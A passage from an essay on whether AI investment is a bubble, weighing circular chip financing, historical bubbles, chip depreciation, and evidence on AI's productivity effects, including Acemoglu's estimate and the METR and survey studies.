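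The full deal was less circular than the example. Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50bn–60bn, of which about $35bn goes to Nvidia. Nvidia planned to invest about $10bn per gigawatt, less than a third of that $35bn, so most of the money had to come from other investors, lenders or customers. The companies had announced a letter of intent, which did not bind either of them to the full amount. Nvidia contributed $30bn to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

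The AMD deal works more like a discount paid in shares. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets of up to $600. At $600, OpenAI's 160m shares would be worth $96bn, more than the chips cost. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

Enron, an American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, also did business with partners whose ability to pay depended on Enron. Its finance chief ran partnerships that promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. Some had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so the protection disappeared when the share price fell. Enron also booked the profits it expected from long contracts as soon as it signed them. In a mildly similar case, Fortune reported in April 2026 that Google's and Amazon's largest source of profit in the previous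 quarter was the rise in value of Anthropic shares they had not sold.

Unlike Enron, which deceived its shareholders about its debts and losses, Nvidia and OpenAI announced their deal, so anyone who distrusted it could subtract the circular part from Nvidia's sales. Karpf himself says the deals are not necessarily fraud. Fortune's *Those daring young con men of Equity Funding* (2025), an article about a memo Nvidia sent to analysts, points out that investing in a customer or lending to it is legal. In the memo, Nvidia said that it was not Enron and that the financing was not circular, because its investments were small beside its revenue and AI start-ups raised most of their money elsewhere. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, replied that he had never called Nvidia Enron: "It is clearly Cisco." Dubach reports the exchange in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*.

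Burry's answer is more useful than the Enron comparison, because a legal and fully disclosed deal can still end badly. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8bn of finance by 2000. When some of them failed, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders. Disclosure also helps only if the accounts are reliable. Investors have less reason to assume this than when Naughton wrote, because Nvidia admitted in late 2026 that its financial controls had weaknesses.

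Karpf expected the government to rescue the industry if it collapsed, rather than prosecute anyone. *Trump's Nvidia intervention is the reverse of how Bush handled Enron's Ken Lay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts the White House's help for Nvidia in November 2026 with the unanswered calls of Enron's chairman. But that help concerned Huang's return as chief executive, so it is only slight evidence that investors in a failed AI company would get their money back.

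### What would be left?

Naughton wrote under the extract from Reich, "I wonder what will be left when it bursts." The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow had already sorted bubbles by whether they leave anything behind in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023).

Fibre was unusually likely to remain useful after its owners failed. Glass in the ground ages slowly, and a new owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, so better technology makes old fibre more useful. Old chips, however, become less useful as technology improves. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work for each dollar of electricity and a new one does five. Once competition pushes the price of a unit below a dollar, running the old chip loses money, even for someone who got it free from a bankrupt company. Chips also fail after years of heavy use, whereas trains still run along routes that Victorian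 companies laid out.

Nobody knows exactly how long AI chips stay useful, but companies' estimates affect the profits they report today. Burry says two to three years. Nvidia defends the usual accounting assumption of four to six, and says customers still use its A100 chips from 2020 heavily. Suppose a cloud company has $100bn of chips and earns $25bn a year from them before counting their cost. If it spreads that cost over six years, it subtracts $16.7bn a year and reports an annual profit of $8.3bn. Over three years, it subtracts $33.3bn a year and reports an annual loss of $8.3bn. If it assumed six years but found after three that the chips were worthless, it would have to write off the remaining $50bn at once.

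But a crash might itself lengthen the chips' lives. They date quickly because Nvidia and its rivals can afford to bring out better ones almost every year. If orders collapsed, fewer new chips would arrive to compete with the old ones, and the buyers of bankrupt companies' data centres could run the old chips cheaply for longer than Burry's figures suggest, though still for years rather than decades.

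In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, concedes the point about chips. He also agrees with Naughton that AI is a bubble and will almost certainly end in bankruptcies and a recession. His evidence is that OpenAI had promised $1.4tn in deals, more than a hundred times its reported revenue of $13bn. But he thinks the bubble may be worth having, citing the economist Carlota Perez. She argued that speculators in railways, electricity and cars paid for infrastructure that made little financial sense at the time, and that other people built profitable businesses on it after the crash. Internet businesses later used cheap fibre from bankrupt companies in the same way.

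Thompson expects AI to leave behind chip factories and electricity supply. Microsoft puts the life of its data-centre sites and power connections at 15 to 20 years, and Amazon said in late 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in a year. How useful the electricity supply would be after a crash depends on its source and location. If the first owner goes bankrupt, a solar farm can still sell electricity for very little, but the next owner of a gas plant has to keep buying gas. A power line to a remote data centre is also less useful than one to a city.

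His other argument concerns inventions. In *Boom*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber say that a shared belief in the future makes each risky project safer, because investors are also funding the other projects it depends on. Thompson's example is a feature Microsoft added to its browser in 1999 while trying to beat Netscape. It let a web page fetch new information without reloading, and later made it practical to do office work in a browser, which benefited people whether or not they owned Microsoft shares.

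Naughton touched on this debate in June 2026, perhaps without meaning to. His blog post of 22 June quoted John Maynard Keynes as saying that "animal spirits", not reason, move the markets, and told readers to compare "the current AI 'investment' bubble". The passage on animal spirits in Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) is mainly about how businesses decide whether to build things. Keynes thought they could never calculate the returns reliably, and that enterprise would fade if they relied on calculation alone. The full passage supports Thompson's argument at least as much as Naughton's. The danger, as the fund manager Tayob (2026) explains in *When confidence does all work*, is that rising share prices increase the confidence that drives them.

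The historians Harford consulted were less impressed by the idea that bubbles can be useful. Odlyzko told him that patient investors profited from the railway mania of the 1830s but not from those of the 1840s and 1860s, and that even the public's gain from the 1860s mania is debatable. Harford also mentions an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers. So AI could be a terrible investment and still benefit society. But Nordhaus's figure is an average, and the last and least sensible project of a boom may not produce anything like that benefit.

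Quinn objects that bubbles lead to bad decisions about what gets built. Rival railway companies planned two, three or even four lines between the same towns, and he says Britain still has an inefficient network as a result. AI companies likewise spend billions each on training similar models. Hobart and Huber would call this duplication experimentation, which is easier to defend for software, where one success can be copied everywhere, than for parallel railway lines. The short life of chips even helps here, because an AI company that buys the wrong ones will replace them within a few years anyway.

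## The September 2026 column: slow adoption and doubts about productivity

Naughton's column of September 2026, *The drone and AI-led future is coming – but …*, is mostly about the war in Ukraine. He reprinted it on Memex 1.1 on 23 September. The economics blogger Noah Smith had written that armies without drones were obsolete. Naughton accepted that small, cheap drones had halted Russia's invasion, and he understood why people compare them to the machine gun, which also made it deadly for a soldier to stand in the open. But neither weapon can capture and hold territory, and both led to stalemate. He thought drones would have a deeper effect only once armies had built them into their doctrine, training and procurement. That takes time, because many people have to give up habits they have had all their careers.

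He then turned to AI, whose enthusiasts are "baffled" that companies and governments are taking it up so slowly. Naughton argues that companies, like armies, have to reorganise first. Companies must change or abandon old processes, give workers and executives new roles, and hire and buy differently, as they did when mainframe computers arrived. This explains a delay without implying that AI is useless, and Naughton expects armies to absorb drones eventually.

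Naughton cites no research on productivity in the column, but two months earlier he had chosen a remark about companies' use of AI as his blog's quotation of the day, which bubbles.town's *Memex 1.1* (2026) reproduces. According to the remark, companies first gave everyone Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which "mostly failed", and then moved on to pilots and trials, which can work up to a point.

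The drone comparison also supports an argument against Naughton. By his own account, Ukraine learned to make and use drones "at warp speed", because an army that adapts slowly may lose the war. A company with loyal customers and long contracts can put off reorganising for years, but not if a competitor uses AI to undercut its prices. New companies have no old processes to abandon. AI may also need less reorganisation than earlier machines, since an AI agent can often work with the software a company already has.

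### The electric motor and the computer

Economists who expect a delay usually cite Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a study of how American factories adopted electricity. DeLong writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that inventors had the dynamo in the 1870s but that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electric power.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so managers had to place the machines where the shafts could reach them. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. Factories gained more when they gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings,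 and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and a company with a sound old one had little reason to replace it. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory productivity rose quickly in the 1920s.

Giving every employee a chatbot is like putting an electric motor where the steam engine stood. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that technologies with many uses rarely have a big effect until companies rethink how they do business.

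Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the same paradox in AI years before ChatGPT and considered four explanations. The hopes for AI might be false, the statistics might miss the gains, a few firms might be gaining at the expense of others, or the technology might need more time. They thought the last of these explained the most.

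The trouble with this explanation is that a technology that will never pay off also shows no early gains. Economists study electricity because it succeeded. Even a successful technology may disappoint after the delay, and Krugman points out that the productivity boom from information technology, which began in the 1990s, faded early. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares such a technology to the light bulb, which raised output per hour as people adopted it but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it led to further inventions, and the microscope did so by improving research. Naughton's argument about reorganisation helps explain when the gains from AI will come, but not how large they will be.

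### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour of work. If a workshop buys a second saw and its joiners make 10% more tables in the same hours, labour productivity rises by 10%. Part of that rise comes from having more equipment, and TFP includes only the rest.

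Acemoglu's method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If tasks that account for a tenth of the economy become 10% cheaper, the whole economy gains about 1%. He therefore needed to know what share of tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each, and he took his inputs from earlier studies:

- AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. This comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated job tasks by whether a language model could greatly speed them up.
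- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, the analysis of images.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost. This is the average of two experiments, in which customer-service staff became 14% more productive and professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of the tasks, about 53.5%.

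The calculation is then short:

19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6% of all tasks

27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4% off the cost of those tasks

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%. His estimate has hardly changed since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave it as roughly 0.55% in June 2026.

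Progress in AI has made the second and third inputs the most doubtful. Svanberg and colleagues estimated the cost of vision systems that a company would have to adapt to its own workplace, whereas the development cost of a general language model is spread over millions of customers. The 27% saving comes from early assistants that helped a person do a task. Models now finish long software tasks by themselves, which can save far more labour. Doubling both inputs would quadruple the result to about 2.6%.

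*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to the 2024 paper, reviews the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. His 0.66% figure covers automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, and new tasks and products. Acemoglu defends these omissions by arguing that generative AI will do little for work that is already automatic, and that some of the new tasks, such as manipulating people online, will be harmful. But new products were a large part of what electricity brought, so a method that leaves them out is a poor way to set an upper limit.

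Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put different published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. They got increases in TFP growth of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, which is about what Acemoglu predicted for ten years in total. The range is wide because the formula depends heavily on inputs that nobody can yet measure well. When they reasoned instead from the history of electricity and information technology, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

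The disagreement matters for Naughton's bubble because customers won't go on paying more for AI than it is worth to them. American output is roughly $32tn a year, so a gain of 0.66% would be worth about $210bn a year once fully realised, or about $790bn across a world economy of around $120tn. By David Cahn's method, customers would eventually have to pay more than twice that, $1.72tn a year, if spending on chips stayed at its October 2026 rate. If Acemoglu is right, it is hard to see how the spending can pay off. On Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, the gain after ten years would be worth over $2tn a year in the United States alone. The comparison is rough, partly because AI companies can also earn money from advertising and entertainment, which don't cut anyone's costs.

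### What happened when people used it

Experiments and company records offer more direct evidence, though AI has improved so fast that much of this evidence is about old models. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

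When METR tried again with newer tools, ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, according to a February 2026 update, though the margin of error included no gain. Many participants had also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. The first trial is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed, but it still gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

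Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied a much larger group in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved an average of about 3% of their working time. Yet the researchers found no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers, such as teachers who now had to check homework for signs of ChatGPT. The records ended in 2024, before AI agents were common.

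Executives give a similar account of their companies. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This fits Naughton's column well if "slow" refers to how deeply companies use AI rather than how many use it, since most already did. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, more than twice the most Acemoglu expects over ten.

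### From hours saved to national output

Official figures show American productivity growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates fluctuate, so the increase over a full year is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts that increase at 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

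The faster period began three years before ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that AI explains the difference. The new rate is also close to the average since 1947, which was 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These figures are for labour productivity, which can rise simply because companies have bought more equipment, including data centres that may never earn back their cost.

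A year earlier, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* had linked productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9% to heavy investment in AI. But productivity was only 1.9% higher than in the same quarter of 2024, according to *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. Growth slowed to 1.6% and then 0.8% in the next two quarters.

A gain as small as the one Acemoglu predicts would not be visible in these statistics. In a routine revision, the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That added nearly 0.2% to the level of productivity, more than the gain Acemoglu predicts over two years. A gain the size of Aghion and Bunel's median estimate would be easier to see, but only after several years, and economists would still have to separate it from everything else that affects output.

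Some people report savings far larger than 3%. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or more than a sixth of a 40-hour week. The researchers came from MIT FutureTech, Google DeepMind and Google, which sells AI. The scientists also estimated their own savings, as METR's programmers had.

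Even if the seven hours are real, they may not lead to a sixth more science. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and its scientists used to produce 25. If AI helps them produce 50, the laboratory still tests 20, and the backlog grows by 30 a year instead of five. Output will rise only when the laboratory buys more equipment or changes how it chooses what to test. This is a small-scale example of Naughton's point about reorganisation.

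The official measure would miss much of this work anyway. It covers businesses but excludes general government and non-profit institutions, where many scientists work. Their discoveries would affect it only after companies turned them into products.

Employees can also save time with AI without making a business more productive. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may take a longer break, or write a second report that nobody needs. In June 2026 Naughton quoted the basketball coach John Wooden's advice never to mistake activity for achievement, and said it applied to much of the "AI-slop" people were producing. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write longer submissions, each may work faster while the case takes as long as before.

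Reorganisation itself can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a company of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its processes. Sales may fall by up to 5% while total hours stay the same, because the statistics don't count a better process as output. When the new process starts to work, sales rise with no matching investment on record, so the figures exaggerate the gain. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later called this pattern the productivity J-curve. It means that flat statistics can hide real progress, but it isn't evidence that any particular company is making progress.

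### Gains that arrive too late

A delay can cost investors in data centres as much as a failure. Suppose a company spends $100m on AI equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. If customers pay it $30m a year after running costs, those payments are worth about $114m at the time of purchase, so the investment is worthwhile. Now suppose customers need three years to reorganise, and pay only $10m a year during that time and the full $30m in each of the last two years. The payments are then worth only $64m at the time of purchase, over a third less than the company spent, even though the investors were right about how much customers would eventually pay.

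A company that buys its equipment in the fourth year earns the full $30m from the start. It may also get better chips for the same money, and its customers will have learned, at the first company's expense, how to use AI.

AI developers can earn revenue before their customers become more productive, because companies pay for AI while they are still running trials. This helps to explain how the developers' sales have grown so fast while most executives see no effect. But executives may cut spending on trials if the gains take much longer than they expected. A company that had borrowed to buy its chips would still owe interest, and might have to sell its data centres before its customers had finished reorganising.
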